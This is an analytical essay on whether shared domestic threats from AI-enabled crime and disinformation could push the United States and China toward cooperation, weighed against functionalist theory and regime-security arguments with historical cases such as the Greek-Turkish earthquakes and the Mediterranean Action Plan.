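# Do shared domestic threats from AI push rival powers toward cooperation?

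## What the question means and how it can be tested

Rival powers are states that treat each other as a main security threat or competitor, whether or not they are at war. They compete over territory, arms, trade and technology, but also face some of the same problems at home, such as epidemics, drug trafficking and fraud. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether shared problems bring rivals closer. Artificial intelligence has revived the disagreement, because the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models, and criminals and propagandists can use those models against people in both countries. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents.

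### The claim

People on both sides of the rivalry make the case for cooperation in similar words. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue, wrote that the two countries have "a shared national interest" in stopping AI-assisted attacks by non-state actors, meaning people and groups who do not act for a government. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, described a world in which small groups gain abilities that only state laboratories once had, and added, "Neither China nor the United States benefits from such a future." Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, identified the common ground as misuse "that neither government can contain alone". Scientists argue more broadly in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety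 Research Priorities* (2026) that nobody gains when malicious actors get help from AI, so even competitors should share some safety information.

A shared domestic threat gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate only if what one government does, or fails to do, changes how much harm the other country suffers. Heart disease kills people in both countries, but each treats its own patients without the other's help. Chan argues that AI misuse meets this condition because of "safety arbitrage", in which offenders use whichever AI system in either country is least restrictive. If American developers block requests for hacking tools and Chinese developers do not, the American block protects Americans very little, and the same is true in reverse. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, accepted this premise but concluded that an agreement between Washington and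 Beijing alone would leave gaps, because offenders can also turn to systems in third countries.

Most of these writers argue that the two governments should cooperate, but a government can have a good reason to do something for years without doing it. Some politicians doubt that the reason is good enough. Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Semafor in May 2026, thought that talks with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Whether shared dangers cause rivals to cooperate is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is what rivals have done when they faced such dangers before.

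The first of the two dangers is AI-enabled crime, in which AI does part of the work. Fraudsters clone the voice of a relative or company director from a recording, then phone the victim with an urgent request for money. Phishers, who send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or payments, used to either send everyone the same crude text or spend hours researching a single target. A language model can write a plausible personal message for each of a great many people. In hacking, Chan describes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) that scan a target for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and adapt the code to get around defences, with hundreds or thousands working in parallel. None of these crimes requires a state's resources. Some capable models are also open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's supervision,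 and the developer cannot cut off a criminal user.

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread on purpose. AI makes it easy to produce a deepfake, such as a realistic video of a political leader saying something the leader never said, or a stream of news articles about a crisis that did not happen. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection, thinks that a deepfake does limited harm on its own and becomes dangerous as part of a coordinated campaign aimed at a society already under strain. Disinformation fits the claim less well than fraud does, because states spread it themselves, sometimes against each other, and governments disagree about which statements are harmful. Sheehan (2026) points out in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China's early AI rules served to protect the state's existing controls on information, and that many parts of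 the Chinese approach conflict with American ideas of free speech.

### What counts as a shared domestic threat

A shared domestic threat is a danger to people or public order inside both rival countries, where neither government is the main source. Examples include a gang that robs pensioners in both Ohio and Hunan, and a virus that spreads in both countries.

Arguments for cooperation on AI often cite Soviet-American nuclear cooperation, which dealt with a different kind of threat. Daniel Castro likened joint work on AI safety to Soviet-American work on nuclear safety, according to a summary of his article by ITIF, an American think tank. An expert quoted by China Daily listed AI-enabled cybercrime among the risks that China and the United States share, but reasoned from the way Washington and Moscow reduced the risk of nuclear war. In a nuclear confrontation, each side threatens the other,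 so each can offer restraint in return for the other's and withdraw it if the other cheats. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays an argument by Boudreaux that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Fraud gangs don't create this mutual vulnerability, because they may steal far more from one country than from the other, and a government may lose little by ignoring gangs that target its rival's citizens.

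*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists risks that no state can manage alone, including criminal groups' use of technology, as one reason for rivals to cooperate. Its example is Chinese-American agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency. It lists avoiding unintended escalation between the rivals as a separate reason.

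A common foreign enemy also differs from a shared domestic threat. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany together, but their alliance ended soon after Germany surrendered. Crime and disease do not end with a surrender, so cooperation against them could in principle last for decades. But they do not threaten to conquer either country, so there is less pressure to put a rivalry aside.

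An incident can begin as a domestic danger and become a danger between rivals. Xiao warned that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate act by its rival, and Chan imagines an attacker who disguises an attack on one country so that it seems to come from another. If the two governments set up a hotline after such an incident, fear of war may explain the hotline better than fear of crime.

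### A scale of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a joint statement to a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues divide it into coordination, in which the parties pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue them jointly. They add that scholars have not agreed on what these terms mean. A scale with more steps makes cases easier to compare. Each step usually requires the rivals to reveal more, or to give up more freedom, than the one before.

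1. Parallel action: each government deals with the danger at home, by similar means. Sheehan's proposal of "AI safety in parallel", under which each country makes its own AI systems safer for the sake of its own security, belongs here.
2. Deconfliction: each side tells the other where and when it will act, so that they do not collide, and neither accepts a joint command. Two police forces in pursuit of the same gang might tell each other the dates of their raids.
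3. Exchange of information: in the early 1960s, Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation.
4. Joint operations: after earthquakes in 1999, Greece and Turkey agreed to form a disaster response unit of two national teams, with 40 members each, that would train and deploy together.
5. Binding rules: the Open Skies Treaty obliged its members to let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over their territory and take pictures.

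The bottom step, parallel action, is barely cooperation. Sheehan expects each country to act "regardless of what the other does", and a government that would have acted the same way without a rival is not cooperating. Parallel action is evidence for the claim only if one side changes its conduct because of the other, for instance by copying a test the other has developed.

The third step is harder than it looks, because sharing safety technology can reveal secrets. The early detonation locks were simple enough for American officials to explain without giving away weapons secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises work by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that more complex technologies required close technical contact and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Similarly, a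 list of telephone numbers that fraudsters use is easy to share, but a method for testing whether a model can hack into a bank is much harder to share because it may teach the recipient something about how to do it.

A high place on the scale doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, either. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. Most current proposals for AI are low on the scale. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practices without negotiation, and Sheehan regards binding agreements as a bonus.

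### Starting, lasting and spreading

Three questions set a common standard for very different cases. Did the shared danger start the cooperation? Did the cooperation survive a crisis between the rivals? Did it spread to other issues? The Greek and Turkish earthquakes of 1999 are a good case to try them on, since researchers have studied them closely and disagree with the popular account.

Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, had come close to war several times since 1974, most recently in 1996 over two uninhabited islets. On 17 August 1999 an earthquake at Izmit killed more than 17,000 people in Turkey, and Greek rescue teams went to help. Three weeks later an earthquake in Athens killed 143 people, and Turkish teams went to help there. Citizens of both countries queued to give blood, and a few offered kidneys. Over the next ten years the two countries made dozens of bilateral agreements,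 compared with 19 in all the time before. On these facts alone, the earthquakes appear to have caused the cooperation.

The dates count against that reading. Koukis, Kelman and Ganapati (2016), in *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction*, note that the two foreign ministers exchanged letters in May and June 1999, then set up a working group on issues including tourism, the environment and organised crime. The earthquakes sped up a thaw that had already begun. Ker-Lindsay (2000), in *Greek-Turkish rapprochement*, reached a similar conclusion, that disasters can multiply diplomatic efforts and make them respectable to the public but should not be assumed to cause them.

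For this reason, starting is the hardest of the three tests. Passing it requires a judgement about what the rivals would have done without the danger, and rivals whose relations are already improving are the most likely to use a common danger as an occasion to cooperate. An earthquake in October 2020 offers a rough comparison, with the same two states and the same kind of disaster but worse relations beforehand. A week later, Yildiz (2020), in *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, predicted that no thaw would come, arguing that the earlier one had depended on a trend already under way. The comparison has clear limits, because this was a forecast and the earthquake killed little more than a hundred people. The earthquakes of February 2023, which killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, fit that argument less well. Relations had been tense, but Greek rescuers came at once,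 and in December the two governments signed a declaration of friendly relations. Both countries had held elections in between, which leaves room for other explanations.

The second test, whether cooperation is durable, is easier to apply. Cooperation is durable if it keeps working through at least one serious crisis between the parties. If it has not yet faced a crisis, it is untested, however long it has lasted. The Greek-Turkish thaw passed this test in May 2006, when a Greek pilot died while intercepting a Turkish military aircraft and the foreign ministers agreed not to let the death disturb the improvement in relations. However, Koukis and colleagues observe that local projects between hostile countries sometimes succeed because national governments pay them no attention. Such cooperation may last for years and still be weak evidence of what the rivals would do when the stakes are higher.

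The third test concerns spillover, the spread of cooperation from one field to others. Greek-Turkish trade grew about sixfold between 1998 and 2008, and in 2010 the two prime ministers celebrated 21 new agreements. Yet those agreements covered fields such as education, energy and tourism, and there was no progress on the territorial disputes. Koukis and colleagues also found that work on disasters and the wider diplomacy no longer affected each other. Growth in several fields at once is therefore poor evidence of spillover. Showing spillover requires evidence of a link between the fields, such as a joint office that took on new tasks or officials who carried a working relationship from one negotiation into the next.

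### The problem of selective cases

Greece and Turkey became the standard example of disaster diplomacy because they did cooperate. Diplomatic Courier's *A friend in need temporarily* reports the finding of Ilan Kelman, who wrote a book on the subject, that help after a disaster usually does not mend strained relations. Failed approaches produce no treaty or joint unit, so historians have much less to write about. Few people outside the field remember, for example, that the United States offered Iran help after the Bam earthquake of 2003. Some observers hoped for a thaw, but the two states are still enemies.

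The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that rivals face a common danger fifty times and cooperate on five of those occasions. Someone who reads only about those five will conclude that common dangers produce cooperation, and will have persuasive examples to support it. A sound sample would start from the dangers and record how the rivals responded to each, including when they did nothing. Nobody has a complete list of common dangers, but researchers can partly correct for this by looking within each case for years, or pairs of states, in which the same danger was present and no cooperation followed.

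Historical cases also differ in how closely they resemble a danger at home. Polio paralysed children in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and hijackers seized aircraft that had taken off from American and Cuban airports, so both dangers meet the definition. Hijacking is more like AI-enabled crime because a hijacker, unlike a virus, can seek out a safe haven, a state that shelters or tolerates offenders who harm other states. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is also a domestic danger, but it kills far more people in the United States than in China.

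Piracy off Somalia bears less directly on the question. The pirates attacked merchant ships far from most of the countries that sent warships. They endangered crews and cost shipowners money, but did not disturb public order in Beijing or Washington. The navies could also work near each other at sea without giving rivals access to their countries' police files, banks or computer networks. Cooperation against fraud or hacking may require some of that access.

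## The functionalist view: joint technical work builds lasting cooperation

The most hopeful answer comes from functionalism, the theory that states which solve technical problems together gradually become more peaceful toward each other. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, set it out in his 1943 pamphlet *A Working Peace System*. The League of Nations had failed to prevent a second world war, and many people were planning its replacement. Some of them wanted to transfer at least part of the state's political power to a global organisation or a world state (Rosenboim 2013). Mitrany thought this was the wrong place to start, because governments writing a world constitution must first agree on who will have power over whom, the matter they are least able to agree on. He proposed starting with jobs that several countries needed done, such as running railways and shipping lines.

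Mitrany's functionalist proposal contains a theory with a definite chain of causes, although he did not present it as one. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, Mitrany (1948) wrote, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety," and complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than work together on a problem.

### Mitrany's chain of causes

Suppose two hostile states share a river that floods them both. Under Mitrany's plan, they would set up an agency solely to control floods. That task would determine who belonged to the agency and what it could do. A third country upstream would join, while a close ally of either state would stay out if it had no land on the river. By the same reasoning, Mitrany thought a railway authority should cover a continent and an aviation authority the whole world. He had seen such bodies work inside single countries. The Tennessee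 Valley Authority managed a river system across several American states without changing their boundaries, and a single board ran London's transport across the territory of many local councils.

Because the agency controls only sluices and water gauges, each government gives up little by joining, and neither has to accept the other's territorial claims. Engineers run it and judge each proposal by whether it reduces flooding. Farmers on both banks receive warnings and lose fewer crops, so they come to rely on the agency and have a reason to protest if their government threatens to leave. The engineers then find that floods depend on how much forest remains upstream. Having seen one agency work, the two governments are more willing to create another for forestry. Students of Mitrany call this growth "ramification". After many such steps, a war would cut off services that people on both sides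 use every day, and their officials would be used to settling disagreements by discussion.

The early steps require little of governments and are plausible even between enemies, but the later ones require much more. Farmers may credit their own government for the dry fields and never hear of the agency. In a crisis, the upstream government may notice that it can use the sluices as a weapon. Mitrany's chain also depends on the two governments agreeing on the problem and not sabotaging the solution, two conditions that rivals often fail to meet.

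### Ernst Haas and spillover

The political scientist Ernst Haas kept Mitrany's idea that cooperation grows from task to task but explained its growth differently. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. The French planner Jean Monnet had designed it to make another war between France and Germany harder to prepare. According to Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, the choice of industries helped Monnet because coal and steel were in decline and governments welcomed a way to share the political damage from closures.

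Haas's neofunctionalism explains spillover by two kinds of pressure, one of which comes from the task itself. Six countries cannot run a common market in steel for long while their taxes, freight rates and wages distort the price of steel, so cooperating on steel creates pressure to cooperate on those matters too. E-International Relations gives the same example.

Such demand achieves nothing until someone acts on it, so the other pressure comes from people with something to gain. Trade unions, employers' associations and firms find that the new institution can give them things their own government can't. *The High Authority of the ECSC, the European Network of Trade Unions* describes how the German trade union federation, for example, obtained important information about German industry through the Community, more than it could get at home, and how this turned its leaders into firm supporters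 of integration. Officials of the common institution, who want more to do, then look for allies among these groups and propose new tasks. Governments that disagree over the proposals often find it easiest to settle by giving the institution wider powers. If this goes on for long enough, people begin to direct their demands to the common institution, and economic integration leads to political integration.

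Haas held that interest groups and politicians support or oppose new institutions after "a calculation of advantage". Because his theory does not depend on goodwill, it is more useful than Mitrany's for rival powers, whose officials are unlikely to start with any. It also places more conditions on success. As Ruggie and colleagues summarise them, cooperation occurs where concern for welfare at home outweighs concern for national power, and where groups exist that can press for welfare inside the government. The theory best fits democracies with many independent associations, although Haas allowed that other political systems might have equivalents.

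### Why technical work does not stay technical

Mitrany hoped to keep politics out of technical agencies, but Haas doubted this was possible and tested the idea in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization. The ILO, founded in 1919, writes common standards on matters such as working hours and gives votes to employers and unions as well as governments. Its age, clear task and members from outside government made it a promising place to look for evidence that technical work could change world politics. Haas coded more than forty years of its labour conventions and found few of the effects that functionalism predicted.

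In a new introduction to the book, Peter Haas, Ruggie and colleagues (2008) attribute the failure to the members' lack of common aims. Workers, managers and governments could agree only on what the political scientist Robert Cox called the "lowest common denominator of neutral technical services". Experts could not settle the members' disagreements, such as those over labour standards. An expert can estimate how many injuries a shorter working day would prevent, but a shorter day also raises costs more for some countries than for others, and no measurement can determine who ought to pay.

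The ILO's later history supports Haas's doubt. Both superpowers were members after the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954, and each used its meetings to attack the other's treatment of workers. The United States left in 1977, complaining that the organisation had become too political, and returned in 1980.

Haas still thought that an organisation could solve technical problems if its tasks were specific and if states could separate them from their core concerns about power and status, which is a matter of degree. Stanley Hoffmann, his best-known opponent, drew a much sharper line between the "low politics" of economic and social coordination and the "high politics" of security and foreign policy. He argued that success in low politics would have little or no effect on high politics. Börzel's *The Disparity of European Integration* quotes his reason, that integrating foreign and military policies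 always means "the acceptance by some of the predominance of others". Economic cooperation can make all the states involved richer, but they cannot all have the final say on when to fight.

Haas denied that technical and political matters were so clearly separate. If they are entangled, joint technical work can change politics, as spillover requires, but a political quarrel can also stop that work, which is awkward for functionalists.

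### Why Haas called the theory obsolescent

Until such a quarrel came in 1965, events in Europe had seemed to confirm the theory (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009, *Neofunctionalism*). That year the French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected to plans for stronger common institutions and majority voting, and withdrew his ministers from the Community's meetings for about seven months. The French returned after a compromise that in practice let any government block a decision it considered vital. The Community survived the crisis, so it counts as durable cooperation, but its powers no longer grew as Haas had expected. By his theory, farmers and firms with a stake in the Community should have deterred a revolt like de Gaulle's. They may have helped bring France back, but they could not prevent the revolt or reverse its effect on voting.

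Haas wrote twice in the 1970s that theories of regional integration were becoming obsolete. His *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976) lists three of their assumptions that no longer fitted what governments did. The theories assumed that integration would end in some definable set of institutions, and that a government torn between its regional partners and outsiders would side with its partners. They also assumed that governments decide by "disjointed incrementalism", which means taking small steps without an overall plan.

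The third assumption matters most for spillover, which depends on small steps whose consequences nobody fully foresees. Haas saw governments trying to avoid piecemeal solutions. They knew by then that energy, industry and trade were connected, so they tried to deal with several connected problems together, which he called "fragmented issue linkage". Governments that look ahead like this can also foresee spillover and refuse the first step. In a 1975 book, quoted at the opening of *The Choice for Europe*, Haas wanted scholars to treat regional integration as one part of the study of "changing patterns of interdependence". He still expected states to cooperate, but no longer expected their cooperation to lead toward a union.

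Haas may have given up on his theory too early. Interest in it revived after European governments signed the Single European Act in 1986 and agreed on a common currency in 1991. Ruggie and colleagues, who were his students and friends, cite the view that he was wrong to abandon it. Yet even they doubt that spillover will go much further in Europe. Governments learned to insulate new bodies from the European Commission and from organised interests, as they did with the European Central Bank, and the same seemed likely to happen with police cooperation. Much of the joint work against AI-enabled crime would be police cooperation. If friendly European governments restrict theirs to keep it from spreading into other areas, rivals are likely to impose tighter restrictions.

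### Experts and a polluted sea

Peter Haas, Ernst's son, proposed a mechanism that could work without a European Community. It relies on epistemic communities, networks of experts who advise governments and share a diagnosis of a problem, standards of evidence and policy goals. Economists in general are not an epistemic community, but a group who all blame inflation on the same cause and recommend the same cure might be. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a collection of studies attributes the influence of epistemic communities to uncertainty. When a problem is complex, politicians may not know what their country's interests are. The specialists they consult explain causes and effects and propose policies, which helps determine what the government wants. If rivals consult members of the same network, they may come to want compatible things.

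His main evidence came from the Mediterranean. In the early 1970s sewage, oil and factory waste were fouling its beaches and fisheries. The United Nations Environment Programme brought the coastal states together, and in 1975 they adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan. A convention followed in February 1976, with rules on dumping from ships and on help during oil spills. Egypt and Israel both signed it, less than three years after fighting a war and three years before making peace. Greece and Turkey signed too, although Turkey had invaded Cyprus in 1974. In 1980 members added a protocol on pollution from land, which was harder to agree on because it affected cities and industries.

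Peter Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, asked why governments went on to comply. He tracked the coastal states' policies over time and compared governments where ecologists and marine scientists had gained influence with those where they had not. He also considered whether France, the strongest state on the coast, had imposed its wishes, and concluded that French power could not explain rules that went further than France had wanted.

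He credited the experts, who gained money, equipment and foreign contacts from the plan, which also gave their governments a reason to consult them. Some took posts in new environmental agencies, where they steered their governments toward new objectives, and together they pressed for stronger and broader rules. The most striking case was Algeria, whose leaders had suspected that pollution control was a way for rich countries to hold back poor ones. Its government came to support the plan as its own marine scientists gained influence.

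The study has weaknesses. Governments choose their advisers, so a government that already wanted cleaner water may have promoted ecologists for that reason. The experts' influence would then be partly a result of the policy. Poorer states had another motive to take part, since the programme paid for laboratories. Critics have also asked whether the plan cleaned the sea. Peter Haas measured what governments did, and a government can comply fully with rules that are too weak to help. In *International environmental regime effectiveness*, Frantzi complains more generally that researchers have studied at length how environmental treaties are negotiated but have rarely examined whether they work once in force.

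Even with these faults, the Mediterranean is the best case for functionalism among hostile states. Pollution clearly started the cooperation, since Egypt and Israel had no warming relationship in 1975 that could have prompted it instead. Members kept meeting after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 and after Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1987 over drilling rights in the Aegean, and they revised the convention in 1995. The evidence for spillover is weaker. Work spread from dumping to land-based pollution and then to protected habitats, but it stayed within the environmental field. The peace between Egypt and Israel came from the aftermath of the 1973 war and from American mediation, and nobody has shown that cooperation among marine biologists contributed to it.

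Pollution was also easier to address because a government that let its factories pour waste into the sea usually spoiled its own beaches first, so it had a reason to act even if its neighbours did nothing. A government that hosts fraud gangs has no such reason if the gangs call only foreigners.

### The objection from American protection

Western Europe is functionalism's greatest success, but critics argue that the American alliance made the technical cooperation there possible. The members of the Coal and Steel Community were on the same side in the Cold War, and American troops protected them from the Soviet Union. Those troops were also stationed in Germany, so France had less cause to fear that a richer Germany would turn its steel into tanks. The United States had therefore reduced the worry about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival, before the technical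 work began. Washington also backed Monnet directly. On this account, rivals without a common protector should not expect the same result.

When France proposed the Community in 1950, Allied forces were still occupying West Germany, which protected France better than a treaty would have. This weakens the functionalist reply that France and Germany were hardly friends then, having fought three wars in seventy years, and that West Germany joined NATO only in 1955.

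A better argument comes from the end of the Cold War. In 1990 John Mearsheimer, an American realist (a scholar who thinks states compete for power because nobody can protect them from one another), predicted that European states would return to their old rivalries once the Soviet threat had gone. Ruggie and colleagues point out that the opposite happened. German reunification frightened the country's neighbours, and they responded by binding it more closely to the rest of western Europe with a common currency. Haas's theory fits that choice well, because governments used the economic institutions they had already built to address a security problem. But NATO survived and some American troops stayed in Europe, so the protection that critics consider essential never fully disappeared.

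Cold War arms control, which involved rivals rather than allies, offers some support for the functionalist view. Adler (1992) applied the idea of epistemic communities to it in *The emergence of cooperation*. American scientists and strategists worked out why each superpower might be safer if both limited their defences against missiles, and they shared this reasoning with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The two governments signed a treaty limiting these defences in 1972. Experts can therefore pass ideas between enemies, though nuclear weapons were not a shared domestic threat.

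Ernst Haas conceded much of the objection before most of his critics made it. In 1961 he wrote that integration outside Europe would "obey impulses peculiar" to each region, and he refused to derive a universal law from the European example. The objection most weakens the last step in Mitrany's argument, from many joint agencies to peace, and does less to weaken the modest claim that a narrow agency can keep working between hostile states. The Mediterranean case is evidence for that claim, and functionalists would add the eradication of smallpox.

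### What functionalists expect of rivals

Functionalists expect rivals who face a common danger at home to start cooperating on a specific task that both governments can separate from their contest for power, and they expect experts to reach agreement before diplomats do. With AI-enabled fraud, bank investigators and telephone engineers would probably be the first to agree, on how the gangs operate, and their first joint product might be a shared list of accounts that receive stolen money. A general agreement on "AI security" would be a poor start, because armies and intelligence services use the same models.

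Once joint technical work is under way, it should outlast a crisis if enough people in each country depend on it. Versions of the theory differ on whose support matters, and so on what to expect from the United States and China. Mitrany relied on grateful citizens, but people rarely notice when a fraud is prevented. Ernst Haas relied on organised groups that can press their government. American banks can do that openly. In China, the Communist Party supervises unions and business associations, and the nearest equivalents are probably ministries and state-owned banks that suffer losses from fraud. Peter Haas relied on experts in official posts. Both countries have such experts, but either government can dismiss them or forbid them to travel.

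Spillover should come slowly and reach neighbouring tasks first. Investigators who trace stolen money across the Pacific, for example, will find banks that don't know who their customers are, and will ask for common rules on identifying customers. Ernst Haas set no timetable for spillover, which makes the theory hard to refute, since a functionalist can always say it needs more time. But it would count heavily against the theory if rivals suspended technical work whenever relations deteriorated, and the officials and companies that benefited from that work made no effort to restore it.

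## The regime-security view: rulers who fear unrest at home make peace abroad

Functionalists expect cooperation between rivals to grow out of the work of engineers, scientists and investigators. Scholars of regime security, a government's safety from overthrow or destabilisation by its own population, focus on rulers instead. They argue that a ruler who fears a rebellion may make peace with a foreign enemy in order to deal with enemies at home. If they are right, a shared domestic threat brings rivals together when it frightens the people in power, but does much less when it harms only ordinary citizens.

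### Omnibalancing

The American political scientist Steven David named the idea "omnibalancing" in 1991. Theories of alliances mostly assumed that states balance against each other, joining forces against any state that becomes threatening. David thought this fitted the Third World badly, because leaders there often had more to fear from their own officers and from rebels than from foreign armies. He counted at least 183 successful coups in the Third World between 1945 and mid-1985, and 174 that failed. He argued that leaders in such countries weigh every threat to their rule, foreign or domestic, and align against whichever is most likely to remove them.

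Suppose a president faces a rebel army in the mountains and an old border dispute with a neighbouring country, which gives the rebels money and shelter. He cannot fight both. The rebels are the greater danger to him, because they want to remove him from office and perhaps kill him, while the neighbour wants only a few valleys. So he gives up the valleys, the neighbour closes its border to the rebels, and he sends the whole army against them. The country has lost land it might have kept, but the president is still in office, which David assumed is what leaders care about most.

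*Who Protects Me from Whom?* (Nakamura 2011) retells one of David's cases, Ethiopia. Ethiopia had long been an American ally, but the United States did not send enough help against Ethiopian insurgents. In 1977 Ethiopia's leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, dropped the American alliance and turned to the Soviet Union, which had spent years arming Ethiopia's enemy Somalia.

David's theory was about states with weak institutions and governments that many of their people did not accept as legitimate. His definition of the Third World excluded the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Japan and all of Europe. An American president who loses popular support usually loses an election, which is much less dangerous than a coup, so applying the theory to great powers requires separate evidence.

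The statistical support is mixed even for the countries David meant. Nakamura studied which threats to leaders of developing countries were associated with new alliances from 1945 to 2001. Foreign threats made no clear difference, as David would expect, and revolutionary threats made an alliance more likely. But milder political threats, such as demonstrations and general strikes, made one less likely. Perhaps only severe unrest drives a leader to look for help abroad. Nakamura also counted alliances rather than reconciliations with rivals, and a leader may want an ally to resist a rival.

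### Land in return for help against rebels

In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, Fravel (2005) extended David's idea from alliances to territorial concessions and tested it on China. After 1949 China had 23 territorial disputes and offered substantial compromises in 17 of them, often accepting less than half of the disputed land. Fravel argues that a government usually does best to leave a border dispute alone, since fighting is risky, giving up land is unpopular and waiting does little harm. Unrest near the border makes waiting more harmful, because the neighbour can shelter rebels or help to catch them.

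China's dealings with Nepal followed this pattern. In 1956 Nepal asked for talks about the border, and China delayed. Then a revolt spread across Tibet, and by early 1959 the rebels, perhaps more than 50,000, controlled most of the region outside the main towns and roads. In October Premier Zhou Enlai told a visiting Nepalese minister that China was ready to negotiate, and by March 1960 the two governments had a preliminary agreement. China received about 6 per cent of the disputed land and half of Mount Everest. Nepal let Chinese troops carry out limited operations on its territory against Tibetan rebels.

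The method worked less well with stronger neighbours. In April 1960 Zhou offered to accept India's position in the eastern sector of their border if India accepted China's in the west. India refused, and the countries went to war in 1962. China tried again with the Soviet Union after the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's failed campaign for rapid growth, and after more than 60,000 Kazakhs fled across the Soviet border. By 1964 negotiators had reached a consensus on the eastern sector of the Soviet border. But Mao complained about land the tsars had taken, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fell from power, and the talks lapsed. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet soldiers killed each other on a stretch of river that the consensus had covered. The two governments finally signed terms nearly identical to the 1964 consensus in 1991, when the Chinese leadership was still shaken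 by the Tiananmen protests and the Soviet leadership was struggling with an economic crisis.

Fear of unrest at home therefore explains China's offers better than it explains the settlements, because the other country also needed its own reasons to accept. That country did not have to face the same threat. The Tibetan revolt threatened China, not Nepal, and Nepal cooperated because China gave it land and a settled border.

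Unrest can also push rulers toward conflict. According to the theory of diversionary war, leaders in trouble pick quarrels abroad so that the public will rally behind them. Argentina's military rulers seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982, days after a large protest in Buenos Aires. But Fravel cites statistical work by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that insecure leaders are on average less likely than secure ones to start an international crisis. An average doesn't predict what a particular ruler will do, but Fravel's comparison of disputes suggests that the choice may depend on whether the other country can help contain the unrest. China compromised at least once in every dispute on its land frontier, where neighbours could help it control restive regions, but hardly ever over remote islands, where they could not.

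### Détente and the unrest of 1968

In *Power and Protest* (2003), the historian Jeremi Suri applied a similar argument to the great powers to explain détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He argues that the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and West Germany all felt threatened by their own people around 1968, and sought stability abroad so that they could restore it at home. He calls the result a "balance of order", in which governments preferred to preserve one another's stability rather than upset it.

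Suri set out his argument at a public discussion summarised in the Wilson Center's *Power and Protest. Global Revolution and the Rise of Detente*. From the early 1950s, governments in both blocs opened their universities to more people, hoping for highly educated graduates who were loyal to the system. Instead, the universities gave students a place to organise and to compare official ideals with official conduct. By 1968, Americans were protesting against the Vietnam War and rioting in cities, students and strikers had brought France to a standstill, and Red Guards had fought each other across China. Suri used sources in four languages and found that the student movements were very similar.

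The leaders responded by giving up the rousing speeches of their predecessors, which had raised hopes they could not meet. They agreed on arms control and trade partly to free up money to pacify their own societies, and negotiated in secret so that critics at home could not interfere. Summits also made them look like statesmen. In *The Big Picture*, Carlin quotes Suri's view that rulers are "deeply concerned with social order", even in countries without elections. The timing fits this account fairly well. West Germany signed a treaty with Moscow in 1970, and in 1972 President Richard Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow and signed agreements limiting nuclear weapons.

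The historian Melvyn Leffler, however, told Suri at the discussion that détente came above all from the changing balance of power. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so both had reason to limit a race that neither could easily win. China and the Soviet Union had become enemies, so China wanted American support and the Soviet Union wanted to keep the other two apart. Nixon also hoped that both communist powers would press North Vietnam to accept a settlement. These motives could have produced détente without any student protests. Some steps toward it came before 1968, including the hotline and the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, and the French president's visit to Moscow in 1966.

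Suri can reply that he never denied the role of power. In his account, unrest made leaders more willing to act on motives they already had. Vietnam is also a poor example of a separate cause, since Nixon wanted to leave largely because the war had divided Americans. Nuclear parity explains why the superpowers wanted to limit missiles, but not why leaders took such care to hide their diplomacy from their own citizens.

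This reply works best for the United States. It is weak for China, because Mao had started the Cultural Revolution himself. Vojtech Mastny, the other commentator at the discussion, questioned Suri's comparison of the Cultural Revolution with the Western protests. Fravel found that China offered no compromises on its borders during the worst years of the upheaval, from 1966 to 1969, and noted that its foreign ministry had partly stopped functioning. China turned to the United States only after the army had restored some order and after the fighting with Soviet troops in 1969. The Soviet case also fits Suri's argument poorly. In 1968 the danger to Moscow was in Czechoslovakia, where a reforming communist government had relaxed censorship, and Leonid Brezhnev responded by invading. In the short run, this unrest in the Soviet bloc delayed détente, because President Lyndon Johnson cancelled plans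 for nuclear arms talks after the invasion, and the talks did not begin until late 1969.

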